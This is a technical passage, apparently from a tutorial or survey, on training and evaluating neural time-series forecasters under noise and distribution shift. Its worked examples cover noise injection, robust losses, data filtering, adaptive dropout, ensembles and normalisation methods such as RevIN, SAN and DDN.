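Ranking measures can still favour a forecast that moves. These measures, such as rank correlation or the return from buying the top-ranked shares, depend on the order of the forecasts and ignore their size. Let the target have mean zero and variance 1, and let z be a predictor with the same mean and variance and a correlation of ρ with the target. The forecast kz then has a squared error of

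1 − 2kρ + k².

With ρ = 0.05, the best multiplier is k = 0.05, which gives a squared error of 0.9975, compared with 1 for the flat forecast. With k = 1, the squared error is 1.90. Both non-flat forecasts have the same correlation with the target. A developer who looks only at correlation would prefer k = 1 to the flat forecast, even though it nearly doubles the squared error. A non-flat forecast has a lower squared error than the flat one only when k is below 2ρ, which is 0.1 here.

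The results on American shares fit this pattern. Given 512 past days, the unchanged Chronos model had a slightly higher squared error than a constant forecast of zero, because its forecasts were too large for their accuracy. Their order still contained some information, since trading on the model's ranking of the shares was profitable before costs.

If prices are a martingale, no ranking measure should do better than chance on average, so a consistently good ranking is evidence against that assumption. Small tests are inconclusive because chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.07 with about 233 independent test windows, as in Andreoletti's euro–dollar data. A correlation of 0.05 is two standard errors from zero only with around 1,600 independent windows.

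Frequency and phase errors are similarly biased against flat forecasts, because a flat line has no frequency or phase to compare. This bias is useful at 20 dB, where a flat forecast misses a strong signal. At −10 dB, it may penalise a model for a flat forecast that is reasonable given the noise. One check is to fit a single multiplier for the forecasts on the validation period and then compare squared errors again. A multiplier near zero means that the size of the forecasts is useless for prediction, even if their order is useful.

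### How a sweep can mislead

Retraining a model at each noise level measures how hard the task becomes, but not what happens to a model already in use. In the grid for the one-weight predictor, the diagonal holds the errors for matching training and test noise. These rise from 0.09 to 0.91 and never exceed the error from predicting the mean. A deployed model keeps its original training as the noise changes, so its errors lie along a single row, where they can reach 8.27.

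Pretraining can also spoil the comparison because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the training data of foundation models often overlap with public benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues removed the benchmark series from their own training data and marked competing models that had partly trained on the test sets. Adding fresh noise to the inputs does not solve the problem, because the model must still predict the original future values, which it may have memorised. Memorisation can also lower the error on clean data and so inflate any ratio that divides by it. Newly generated series and readings recorded after the model's release avoid both effects.

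Averaging error over time can hide a regime in which the model fails. The weight of 0.8, fitted at a noise variance of 0.25, was better in the quiet regime, while the weight of 0.2, fitted at a variance of 4, was better in the noisy one. If the noisy regime takes up less than 20% of the test period, the weight of 0.8 has the lower average error, even though it does far worse than predicting the mean whenever the noise is high. Above 20%, the ranking reverses, although neither model has changed. The sweep should therefore report the error for each noise regime separately, along with the share of time each regime is expected to last.

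## How to train a model for more than one noise level

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 each work well in one noise regime and badly in the other, so a developer who expects both needs a different method. The right method depends on what the developer knows about the future noise. If they know its size and correlation, they can simulate it in training. If they know only a range, the network has to estimate the noise level from its input. Often they know nothing about the future noise, only that the training history contains faults or that the network overfits. Robust losses, data filters, dropout and ensembles help in those cases, but they mainly limit the harm from noise in the training data and do much less against stronger noise later.

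### Adding noise to the training inputs

Take a linear model that forecasts y as w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. At each training step, add fresh independent noise n with mean zero and variance t to every input and leave the target alone. The squared error becomes (y − w·x − w·n)². Averaging over the noise removes the cross-term, because n has mean zero, and leaves the variance of w·n:

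average loss = (y − w·x)² + t × (sum of squared weights).

The added term is the ridge penalty on large weights, with strength t. In the one-weight example, the training readings already contain noise of variance 0.25. Injecting noise of variance 3.75 changes the loss to (1 − w)² + 0.25w² + 3.75w², which is smallest at w = 0.2. Training on real data with a noise variance of 4 would give the same weight, but with injection the developer needs only the variance of the new noise, not readings from the new regime.

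The penalty also reduces memorised noise. It multiplies the fitted weight in an input direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + t). For the two adjacent readings with a correlation of 0.98, the sum had variance 1.98 and the difference had variance 0.02. The weight on the difference was mostly due to chance. Injected noise of variance t = 0.25 reduces that weight to 7% of its fitted value but keeps 89% of the weight on the sum.

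In 1995, Christopher Bishop showed in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that small input noise similarly acts as a penalty when training neural networks. The penalty is approximately t times the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. The derivation uses the same Taylor expansion as Borovykh and colleagues' curvature measure. For squared error, the curvature of the loss has one part that depends on the squared slopes and another that multiplies the forecast error by the network's curvature. Near the best fit, the forecast errors average to zero for any given input, so the second part drops out. The approximation is inaccurate for large noise, but a developer can still train on the noisy inputs.

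The injected noise should match the expected noise in correlation as well as size. If a drifting sensor adds the same error to every reading in the window, the penalty becomes t times the square of the summed weights. An average of 16 readings, each with a weight of 1/16, has a penalty of t/16 under independent noise but t under a shared error. A rule based on the difference between two readings, with weights of +1 and −1, has a penalty of 2t under independent noise and zero under a shared error. Training with independent noise for a drifting sensor would therefore discourage rules like this one, which the drift does not affect.

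### The price of one fixed rule

Suppose that the signal has variance 1 and that the noise variance is 0.25 half of the time and 4 the other half. The average noise variance is 2.125, so the single weight with the lowest average error is 1/(1 + 2.125) = 0.32. Its error is 0.49 in the quiet regime and 0.87 in the noisy one, for an average of 0.68. Using a separate optimal weight for each regime would reduce the errors to 0.20 and 0.80, for an average of 0.50.

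Most of that cost falls on the quiet regime, where the compromise more than doubles the error. A developer can choose a different balance:

| Weight | Reason for choosing it | Error at noise variance 0.25 | Error at noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Best in the quiet regime | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 0.4 | Same excess error in both regimes | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | Lowest average error | 0.49 | 0.87 |
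| 0.2 | Best in the noisy regime | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The share of noisy windows in the training set also matters. If only a tenth of the windows are noisy, the weight that is best on average rises to 0.62 and the error in the noisy regime rises to 1.66, which is worse than always predicting the mean. A developer who cares most about rare noisy periods should include them in training more often than they naturally occur.

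### Reading the noise level from a long window

A linear model cannot avoid this compromise because it applies the same weights to every window, whereas a neural network can learn to rely less on the readings when they are more scattered. In the example, the readings have variance 1.25 in the quiet regime and 5 in the noisy one. Choosing the likelier regime from four independent Gaussian readings is wrong about 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for 16 readings. With 168 readings, mistakes are so rare that a suitable network could perform nearly as well as each specialist in its own regime. If the size of the signal can also change, the variance of the readings is no longer enough to identify the noise level, and the network has to use their correlation too.

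A network will learn to adjust to the noise level by measuring the scatter of the readings only if it sees many noise levels in training. When every training window has a noise variance of 0.25, multiplying the latest reading by 0.8 is right for all of them, and measuring the scatter would not reduce the loss. Training at two levels teaches the network to tell those two apart but does not determine how it behaves at other variances, such as 1 or 20. It is better to draw a new variance for each window, for example evenly on a logarithmic scale, and keep it for the whole window. If the variance were redrawn at every reading, the earlier readings would contain no information about the reliability of the latest one.

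Some training windows should still include a change of noise level, because real shifts can occur partway through a window. Suppose the noise variance jumps from 0.25 to 4, and 20 of the window's 168 readings come after the jump. The average variance of the readings is then about 1.70, which gives a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.2. The resulting error is 1.56, almost twice the lowest possible. A network trained on such windows can learn to rely more on recent scatter.

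Injecting noise can only make data noisier, so a developer whose historical data has a noise variance of 4 cannot use it to create quiet windows and will need real data, a simulator or a better sensor. It is also unclear how much of the gap networks close in practice. Rubinstein trained each network at a single amplitude, and Tan and colleagues trained a new model at every noise level, so neither experiment measures this.

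### Robust losses

Sometimes most of the history is accurate but a few values are badly wrong. Squared error gives these outliers great influence because a point's influence on the fit grows in proportion to its error. The Huber loss limits this influence. For a forecast error r and a threshold δ, it equals ½r² when |r| is at most δ, and δ(|r| − ½δ) otherwise.

Suppose that five training targets follow nearly identical input windows: 12, 12, 14, 14 and a faulty 43. The true level is 13. A model trained with squared error would learn to predict the mean, 19. With the Huber loss and δ = 2, it would learn to predict 13.5, where the two readings of 12 pull the prediction down by 1.5 each, the two readings of 14 pull it up by 0.5 each, and the faulty reading pulls it up by 2, the maximum for any reading. If the faulty reading were 430, the mean would rise to 96.4 but the Huber estimate would stay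 at 13.5.

A robust loss protects only against faulty targets. In a linear model, a training example changes each weight in proportion to the capped error times the input, so a faulty input of 430 still has a large effect. A robust loss also does not prepare a model for stronger Gaussian noise. With a Gaussian signal and Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, squared error, absolute error and the Huber loss all give a weight of 0.8, and all three models have an error of 2.60 when the noise variance reaches 4.

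In *RobustTSF*, Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024) analyse when absolute error is robust to faulty targets. They assume that a share η of the targets is wrong, either by a constant offset or because a fixed value replaces missing readings. Under squared error, the best forecast shifts towards the false value by a fraction η of the distance between the true and false values. In the example above, one target in five is wrong by about 30, which explains the shift of 6. Under absolute error, moving the forecast towards the false value reduces the error on each faulty target and increases it by the same amount on each correct one. If fewer than half of the targets are faulty, the move therefore increases the average error.

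This argument assumes that the inputs fully determine the true target. If the targets also contain ordinary noise, a model trained with absolute error learns the median of all targets, sound and faulty, which can differ from the true level. If the sound targets are Gaussian and 30% of all targets are faulty and lie far above them, that median is 0.57 standard deviations too high. It is still far better than the mean, which shifts without limit as the faults get larger.

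### Dropping suspect data

Faults in the inputs require another approach. Cheng and colleagues trained an LSTM on windows of 16 readings and placed the faults at the front, middle or back of the window. On electricity data, the mean absolute error was 0.182 with clean inputs. When 20% of the readings had a constant offset, the error stayed at 0.182 with faults at the front, but rose to 0.183 with faults in the middle and 0.219 with faults at the back, next to the value being predicted. Road traffic data showed the same pattern.

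One method discards training windows that have faults close to the target. It first fits a trend to the series by minimising the absolute deviations from the trend plus a penalty on its bends. It then scores each window by how far its final readings deviate from the trend; the main experiments used only the last reading. It removes windows that score above 0.3 standard deviations and trains the network on the rest with absolute error as the loss. The score does not depend on the target, so the filter does not remove windows merely because they are hard to forecast.

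The table shows Cheng and colleagues' mean absolute errors on electricity data after the last training epoch. They added the faults only to the training data.

| Training method | No added faults | 30% constant offset | 30% missing values | 30% Gaussian faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.205 | 0.258 | 0.354 | 0.255 |
| Absolute error | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.219 |
| RobustTSF | 0.177 | 0.190 | 0.204 | 0.177 |

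The paper also reports each method's error at its best epoch, but that epoch is chosen by test error, which a developer could not do. Both parts of the method reduce the error. Replacing absolute error with squared error raised the best-epoch error for 30% missing values from 0.194 to 0.249, and replacing the trend filter with a detector based on forecast errors raised it for constant offsets from 0.183 to 0.217.

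*Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* uses two masks to remove single time steps, rather than whole windows, from the loss. With sliding windows, the network forecasts the same time step many times in each pass through the data, and the uncertainty mask drops the steps whose forecast errors vary most. The observed value is the same each time, so this variation comes entirely from the forecasts. The mask therefore finds steps where the network's forecasts are unstable, and it would keep a very noisy target if the forecasts for it were steady.

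The anomaly mask compares the network with a small reference model, usually the linear model DLinear. Suppose the network's error is 2.0 at two time steps, while the reference model's is 1.9 at the first and 0.5 at the second. The first step is probably a fault, because neither model can predict it. The second contains something the network has yet to learn. The method subtracts the reference error from the network's error, giving 0.1 and 1.5, and leaves the steps with the smallest differences out of the loss. It repeats the comparison throughout training, so a step that was left out can be included again later.

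Selective learning lowered the error in all 192 combinations of model, data set and horizon. Squared error fell by an average of 6.5% for iTransformer, 8.4% for TimesNet and 37.4% for Informer, a 2021 Transformer that overfits easily. Masking the same share of steps at random gave no benefit. However, the masking shares were tuned for each data set while the models' other settings were left unchanged. The smaller gains may partly reflect this extra tuning.

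On exchange rates, the best anomaly mask dropped 90% of the time steps. This is plausible for a series with almost no learnable pattern, but comparing the results with a no-change forecast would show whether the network learned anything useful from the remaining 10%.

Filters can also discard real but rare events. For example, electricity demand might surge by 30 units on 1% of days, always after a sudden cold front that appears in the inputs. A network that never learns this connection would add 0.01 × 30² = 9 to its mean squared error. Its mean absolute error would rise by only 0.3, so a developer who looks only at that score could miss the problem. The paper on selective learning argues that its changing masks let a network learn common patterns first and rare ones later. A developer should still inspect a sample of the dropped points and score known events separately.

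Filtering noisy windows out of the training data is safe only if the noise will not recur after deployment or if the deployed system catches it before it reaches the model. In the example with two equally common noise levels, a perfect filter would drop every noisy window, so the model would train only on quiet ones. Its error in the noisy regime would be 2.60, compared with 0.87 for a model trained on everything.

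### Dropout that depends on the window

Dropout sets a randomly chosen share p of a network's internal values to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. This makes it harder for the network to memorise single examples. Ordinary dropout uses the same p for every window. *DropoutTS* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises p for noisy windows and lowers it for clean ones, in five steps.

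1. Fit a straight line to the window by least squares and subtract it. The Fourier transform in the next step treats the window as if it repeated forever, so a trend would create an artificial jump between the end and the start.
2. Compute the amplitude at each frequency, take logarithms so that strong frequencies don't hide weaker ones, and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate the spectral flatness, which is the geometric mean of the original amplitudes divided by their arithmetic mean. Four equal amplitudes give a flatness of 1, while amplitudes of 16, 1, 1 and 1 give 2/4.75 = 0.42. White noise has a flat spectrum and a regular cycle has a peaked one. The flatness sets a threshold, and frequencies below it are mostly removed.
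4. Rebuild the window from the remaining frequencies and the trend. The mean absolute difference from the original window is its noise score.
5. Rescale the scores within each training batch to between 0 and 1 and convert them to dropout rates between 0.05 and 0.5. At the recommended starting setting, the cleanest window in the batch has a rate of 0.05, one halfway up the scale has 0.31 and the noisiest has 0.44.

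The fifth step limits how well the method can handle a change of regime. Because the scores are relative to the batch, multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves every dropout rate unchanged. The method therefore responds to differences between windows but not to the overall noise level. Developers also switch dropout off after training, so the method does not respond to new noise once the model is in use.

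Adaptive dropout helps by limiting how much a flexible network memorises from its noisiest windows. It does not give a fixed linear rule a separate response to each regime, as its link to the ridge penalty shows. In a linear model, dropout at rate p multiplies each input by a random factor with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). Zhong and colleagues use the same ratio in their analysis as the strength of a penalty on squared weights. The ratio is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.05 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. In the example with two noise levels, applying these rates to the quiet and noisy windows respectively lowers the best single weight from 0.32 to 0.18, below even the noisy specialist's 0.2.

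Zhong and colleagues tested DropoutTS on Synth-12, a set of artificial series that combine trends, cycles of changing frequency and cycles of changing size. They added Gaussian noise, spikes and missing values together, at five levels from 23.8 dB to 7.4 dB. The models took 96 values as input and forecast between 96 and 720. The table gives the mean squared error between the forecasts and the clean signal, without and with DropoutTS. TimeMixer is a recent network built from perceptron layers.

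| Model | Lowest noise | Highest noise | Average reduction over five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.966 → 0.514 | 0.828 → 0.464 | 46.0% |
| Crossformer | 0.450 → 0.386 | 0.409 → 0.360 | 11.4% |
| TimesNet | 0.902 → 0.848 | 0.742 → 0.717 | 3.6% |
| PatchTST | 0.542 → 0.530 | 0.552 → 0.541 | 2.8% |
| iTransformer | 0.523 → 0.519 | 0.535 → 0.532 | 1.0% |
| TimeMixer | 0.545 → 0.542 | 0.536 → 0.531 | 0.7% |

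The method helps most where a model overfits badly. The 46% gain for Informer is substantial, but a developer who already uses PatchTST, iTransformer or TimeMixer can expect gains of only 0.7% to 2.8%. The tables omit the spread across repeated runs, so the smallest gains could be chance. The pattern was similar on seven real data sets, with an average reduction of 34.2% for Informer and 1.1% for iTransformer.

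An inaccurate noise score can be worse than no score. When Zhong and colleagues left out the detrending step, their method's average error was 42% higher than that of ordinary dropout with a fixed rate of 0.1. With the step included, it was 7% lower.

Several errors in the table fall as the noise rises. Crossformer's error, for example, drops from 0.450 to 0.409. Zhong and colleagues call this the fixed dropout paradox and explain that the models have too little regularisation on clean data and that the noise adds more. This fits the derivation for injected noise, since noisier inputs act like a stronger ridge penalty.

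Rescaling could also make errors fall as noise rises, and it probably did in Tan and colleagues' benchmark. If each noisy series is standardised to unit variance, the signal makes up 99.6% of that variance at the lowest noise level and 84.6% at the highest. Dividing the errors by these shares turns Crossformer's 9% fall into a 7% rise and Informer's 14% fall into a 1% rise. Tan and colleagues describe DropoutTS as resolving the paradox, but Informer's and Crossformer's errors still fall with rising noise when the models use it. A test on a fixed scale, with training noise and test noise varied separately, would settle the question.

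The method's main weakness is that it assumes a signal consists of a few strong frequencies. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for broad spectra, as in chaotic series, but say such series cannot be forecast anyway. That claim is too strong, because many chaotic series are predictable over short horizons. A single spike has equal amplitude at every frequency, so a sudden, real surge in demand also raises the noise score and therefore the dropout rate. The method makes the opposite mistake with slowly drifting noise, which the filter keeps as signal because its power lies in a few low frequencies.

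Still, a high dropout rate is milder than deletion, and the two can be combined. For Informer on the influenza data with a horizon of 60 weeks, DropoutTS reduced the squared error by 8.6%, selective learning by 19.6% and both together by 21.2%. Smoothing the inputs was less reliable. A strong low-pass filter reduced Informer's mean absolute error on these data by 1.7% but increased PatchTST's by 4.7%.

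### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the forecasts of several networks. If each of M forecasts has variance V around its expected value and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average has variance

V × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

With ρ = 0, the variance falls to V/M. With ρ = 0.6, five networks reduce it by only 32%, and no number of networks can reduce it by more than 40%. Networks trained on the same history memorise much of the same noise, so training them on different parts of the history helps lower ρ.

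Averaging networks also reduces sensitivity to new input noise, but only the part that comes from memorisation. Suppose each network has a true slope of 0.8 and memorised slopes whose squares sum to 0.5, and the memorised slopes are independent across networks. If the input noise variance rises by 3.75, a single network's error rises by 3.75 × (0.64 + 0.5) = 4.28. Averaging five networks reduces this rise to 2.78. Averaging more networks can't reduce it below 2.40, the amount due to the slope of 0.8 that all the networks share.

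In *DeepBooTS*, Liang, Chen and colleagues present variance reduction as a remedy for concept drift. They split the forecast error into squared bias, variance and irreducible noise, hold the bias and the noise fixed, and conclude that variance determines the damage from drift. They then prove that averaging independent, identically distributed forecasts lowers the variance without changing the bias. The proof is sound, but averaging does not repair the damage when a changed signal alters the bias, or when stronger noise raises the irreducible error and makes the old weights wrong.

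DeepBooTS is a single network whose blocks act as the members of an ensemble. Each block processes its input, subtracts the result from the input and passes the remainder to the next block. Each block also makes a forecast, subtracts the forecast it received from the previous block and passes on the difference. If three blocks forecast 2, 5 and 16, the output is 16 − (5 − 2) = 13. Learned gates control how much passes from one block to the next.

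Liang and colleagues derive a variance bound for this design by assuming that the blocks' errors are independent and identically distributed. This assumption is unlikely to hold because the blocks train together and each works on what the previous one left over. In their ablations, subtracting forecasts instead of adding them reduced the error by less than 1% on traffic, electricity and weather data, while adding gates to the input stream reduced it by 2% to 4%.

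The paper reports an average improvement of 15.8%, which matches its main table if one compares the version of DeepBooTS that reads 336 past values with iTransformer, whose published results use 96. When both use 96, the average improvement is 4.8%. Compared with the best competitor on each data set, the 96-value version ranges from 5% better on traffic to 5% worse on solar power. The design seems to resist overfitting, because it still worked well with 16 blocks while iTransformer overfitted seriously at eight. The benchmarks did not vary the noise level in a controlled way, so they don't show how the network performs under a new noise regime.

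### Which method suits which change

The table is meant for developers who have already checked for overfitting within the old regime, because that check shows whether there is any overfitting for dropout or an ensemble to reduce.

| What the developer expects | Suitable training method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger input noise of known size and correlation | Inject matching noise into the inputs | Less accurate forecasts if the noise stays low |
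| Input noise anywhere within a known range | Long windows, with a randomly drawn noise level for each | Slow response just after a sudden change |
| More noise in the targets alone | A loss that also learns the variance | The forecast values themselves do not improve |
| A history with faulty targets | Huber loss or absolute error | Biased forecasts if genuine values are skewed |
| A history with faulty inputs that will not recur | Filter the training windows | Loss of rare real events |
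| The same noise as before, but a network that overfits | Dropout, selective learning or an ensemble | No protection against an outdated weight |
| A temporary pattern that may reverse | Trusted outside knowledge, for example through prior knowledge distillation | The trusted pattern may also be temporary |

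## How to rescale inputs, and which shifts rescaling cannot remove

Training on several noise levels prepares a network for noise that the developer can anticipate. Rescaling instead changes the data, bringing each window to a standard level and scale before it enters the network. This protects a forecaster against some shifts that never occurred in training, but not against a rise in noise variance alone.

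Rescaling inputs matters more for non-linear networks than for linear ones. In *GAS-Norm*, Urettini, Atzeni and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer network on a Lorenz system, a standard source of chaotic series, and compared it with the same network without its non-linear activations. They then shifted the test data and changed its scale. The non-linear network was more accurate near the training range, but further away it quickly became much worse than the linear one.

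### Normalising one window at a time

*Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced RevIN, the standard form of instance normalisation. RevIN has five steps.

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the input window x.
2. Normalise the window: z = (x − μ)/σ.
3. Apply u = αz + β, where α and β are learned numbers that stay the same for all windows.
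4. Let the network g turn u into a normalised forecast g(u).
5. Reverse the rescaling: forecast = σ(g(u) − β)/α + μ.

The official *RevIN (ICLR 2022)* code computes μ and σ separately for each variable in each window. Implementations add a small constant to σ to avoid division by zero.

The running example's first window is (14, 8, 12, 6), with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The normalised window is (1.26, −0.63, 0.63, −1.26). Let α be 1 and β be 0, and suppose the network has learned to output −0.9 times the latest normalised value. It outputs 1.14, and step 5 gives 10 + 3.16 × 1.14 = 13.6. The signal's next value is 13, and the next reading is 12.

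Berthelier and colleagues tested which steps matter, using PatchTST on dates and users that were not in the training data. Step 3 made almost no difference, so a developer can leave it out. Computing the training loss before step 5, on normalised forecasts and targets, considerably reduced the squared error on electricity data, from 0.93 to 0.59 with a look-back of 168 hours and a horizon of 24. A likely reason is that users with high consumption no longer dominate the loss.

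### Why changes of level and scale cancel

Let f be the whole forecaster, steps 1 to 5, and let a be any positive number and b any number. Multiplying every reading by a and adding b changes the window's mean to aμ + b and its standard deviation to aσ. The normalised window stays the same:

(ax + b − aμ − b)/(aσ) = (x − μ)/σ.

The network therefore receives the same input and gives the same output. Writing h for that output after the learned rescaling has been undone, step 5 gives

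f(ax + b) = aσh + aμ + b = a(σh + μ) + b = a f(x) + b.

This property, called equivariance, holds for any network, trained or untrained. It requires a > 0, because a negative value turns the normalised window upside down. The small constant added to σ also breaks it slightly when a window is almost flat. Researchers have checked released traffic forecasters for the same property.

Adding 20 to every reading in the example moves the forecast from 13.6 to 33.6 and the next reading from 12 to 32, so the error is still 1.6. Doubling every reading doubles the forecast to 27.2 and the error to 3.2. The standard deviation doubles too, so the error relative to it does not change.

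The benefit can be very large on series that differ mainly in level and scale. In Berthelier and colleagues' electricity test, RevIN had an error of 0.93, compared with 23.55 for fixed scaling, which uses one mean and one standard deviation from the training data for every window. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a simple linear model with RevIN beat most deep models on standard data sets, so rescaling can matter more than architecture.

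On road traffic data, by contrast, RevIN's error was 12% to 19% higher than that of fixed scaling. Level and scale differed little between sensors and periods, and when there is little shift to remove, rescaling mostly discards information.

### Why the noise mismatch remains

If the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the readings have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12. Normalisation reduces the signal's standard deviation to 0.89 and the noise's to 0.45. If the noise rises to 2, the readings have a standard deviation of 2.24, and normalisation gives 0.45 for the signal and 0.89 for the noise. The normalised window has unit variance in both regimes, but the noise goes from half the size of the signal to twice its size.

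These are the quiet and noisy regimes of the one-weight predictor. Its best weights, 0.8 and 0.2, are the squares of 0.89 and 0.45. For a linear rule without a constant term, multiplying the forecast by σ undoes the effect of dividing the input by σ. The quiet-regime weight of 0.8 therefore still gives an error of 2.60 in the noisy regime, where the best weight gives 0.80.

Rescaling can create an error. Suppose a network identifies the phase of a regular cycle perfectly, however noisy the window is. In the quiet regime, it learned to output a cycle with a normalised standard deviation of 0.89. In the noisy regime, it outputs the same cycle, but step 5 multiplies it by 2.24 instead of 1.12. The forecast is then twice as large as the true cycle. Its squared error against the signal is 1, no better than always predicting the mean, whereas the same network with fixed scaling would have no error.

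Normalisation also prevents a network trained on many noise levels from using the variance of the readings to tell the regimes apart. It does not change the correlation between neighbouring readings, which in the running example is −0.9 when the noise variance is 1 and −0.5 when it is 9. If the signal has no such regular pattern, the normalised readings may not show which regime they came from.

The problem arises because rescaling multiplies the forecast by the size of the readings, but the forecast's correct size depends on how much of the readings is predictable. A separate output scale could correct this. In the one-weight example, multiplying the forecast by a further 0.25 turns the old weight of 0.8 into the correct 0.2. Some methods adjust normalisation parameters after deployment and could learn such a factor once enough outcomes arrive.

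### Information lost with the level

Equivariance is a disadvantage when the level itself helps to predict the future. Suppose a solar plant's equipment limits its output to 100 units. After the window (60, 70, 80) comes 90, but after (80, 90, 100) comes 100, because the plant has reached its limit. Both windows normalise to (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the network must give the same normalised forecast for both. If the windows are equally common, the best compromise is to forecast 85 after the first and 105 after the second. Both forecasts are wrong by 5, and the plant cannot produce 105. Berthelier and colleagues use a similar saturating signal to make this point.

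*Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) uses the term over-stationarisation for the wider problem that normalisation can make different windows look too similar, which is especially harmful when a model has to forecast sudden bursts. The proposed remedy still normalises the inputs, but passes the removed mean and standard deviation to the Transformer's attention layers, which set how strongly each time step influences the others. One small network computes a positive multiplier for the attention scores from the window and its standard deviation, and another computes a shift from the window and its mean.

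The multiplier controls how concentrated the attention is. If two time steps have scores of 1 and 0, they receive 73% and 27% of the attention weight. Multiplying the scores by 4 changes this to 98% and 2%. A model could learn to spread its attention more widely in windows with a large standard deviation. But signal and noise both contribute to the standard deviation, so an increase in it does not by itself show which of the two has grown.

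### When the horizon has different statistics

RevIN converts the forecast back to the original scale using the mean and standard deviation of the input window, but the future values may have a different mean and standard deviation. For example, if the input is 10, 12, 14, 16 and the next values are 18, 20, 22, 24, the mean rises from 13 to 21. RevIN adds back only the 13, so the network has to predict the other 8 itself.

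*Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses separate statistics for input and output. One small network produces the level and scale used to normalise the input window, and a second produces those used to restore the forecast. During training, an extra loss term pulls the second network's level towards the true mean of the horizon.

In the version they tested, however, the output scale is the root mean square distance of the past readings from the predicted future level, not a forecast of future variability. If the model correctly predicts a level of 21 in the rising series, the output scale is 8.3, while the horizon's true standard deviation is 2.2. Larger noise in the window also raises both the input and output scales, so the design does not provide the smaller output scale that the one-weight example requires.

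Fan and colleagues found that Dish-TS gave errors 8% to 36% lower than RevIN's when Autoformer was the forecaster. Later studies did not reproduce this advantage. In *NoRIN*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) trained PatchTST with Dish-TS three times on exchange rates at a horizon of 336 days. The error averaged 6.07, with a standard deviation of 8.30, compared with 0.37 for RevIN. This may be partly because Fan and colleagues used raw data, whereas such benchmarks usually apply fixed scaling first.

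*Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAN, which divides the input window into slices, such as single days, and normalises each by its own mean and standard deviation. SAN first trains a small network to forecast both statistics for every future slice. It then freezes this network and trains the main forecaster, using the forecast statistics to return each slice of the output to its original scale.

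SAN can follow a trend or a change of scale within the window, but it also magnifies quiet slices. If the signal is flat for a day and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, normalisation multiplies that noise by ten. SAN also predicts the future standard deviation of the readings, including noise, and uses it to restore the scale of the main network's forecast. After a lasting rise in noise, that scale will still be too large unless the main network has learned to compensate.

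*DDN* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) computes a mean and standard deviation around every time step, using seven readings by default. It does this for the original series and for its slow and fast components, obtained with a wavelet transform. A learned weight combines the two normalised versions, and small networks forecast the future means and standard deviations.

Separating slow from fast components can help with noise, but only partly. If the signal changes slowly and the noise is independent, the slow component contains nearly all of the signal and about half of the noise variance. In the example with noise rising from 0.5 to 2, the signal's share of the amplitude in the slow component falls from 0.94 to 0.58. Without the separation, it falls from 0.89 to 0.45. The fast component is mostly noise, and normalising it separately makes it as large as the slow one.

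The table gives squared errors for FEDformer, a Transformer model, averaged over four forecast horizons. Liu and colleagues and Dai and colleagues reported these results. The station data are hourly measurements from electrical transformers.

| Data | Fixed scaling | RevIN | Non-stationary Transformers | Dish-TS | SAN | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
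| Traffic | 0.609 | 0.647 | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.572 | 0.473 |
| Weather | 0.320 | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.398 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| Station 1 | 0.430 | 0.463 | 0.456 | 0.461 | 0.447 | 0.437 |
| Station 2 | 0.427 | 0.465 | 0.481 | 1.004 | 0.404 | 0.385 |

RevIN did worse than fixed scaling on three of the five data sets, including traffic. Feeding the statistics it removes back into attention changed its error by less than 4%. SAN and DDN improved on RevIN on every data set except weather, where Liu and colleagues suspect that SAN removes too much. DDN's gain came mainly from the frequency components. In its ablations with two other forecasters, using only these components raised the error by at most 3.4%, while leaving them out raised it by up to 8%.

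SAN's advantage may also depend on the implementation. In Zhang and Xiao's runs with the linear model DLinear, SAN and RevIN had nearly identical errors on the transformer data, often equal to three decimal places. Either the forecast statistics added nothing there, or the statistics network had barely learned anything. None of these benchmarks changed the noise while holding the signal fixed, so we cannot tell from their rankings which method works best under a new noise regime.

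### Short windows and outliers

All these methods rely on estimated statistics. With independent Gaussian readings, the standard deviation estimated from a window of n values is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2(n − 1)). That is 4% for 336 readings, 14% for 25 and 29% for the seven that DDN uses at each step. Windows that cut a cycle short add another error. For example, a signal that alternates between 13 and 7 has a constant level of 10, but any three consecutive values average either 11 or 9. Choosing windows that cover complete cycles avoids this error.

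One faulty reading can do more damage than a short window. If the last value in the running example is 86 instead of 6, the mean of the eight readings rises from 10 to 20 and the standard deviation from 3.2 to 25.1. The range of the seven correct readings shrinks from 2.5 normalised units to 0.3, so their pattern is hard for the network to detect. The median rises only from 10 to 12, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their median, stays at 3.

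Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, used DLinear to compare RevIN with rescaling by the median and MAD. On electricity data with a horizon of 96 hours, RevIN raised the squared error from 13.3 to 104.0, while the median and MAD gave 12.9. RevIN's mean absolute error only nearly doubled, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a small number of very large errors must account for most of the squared error.

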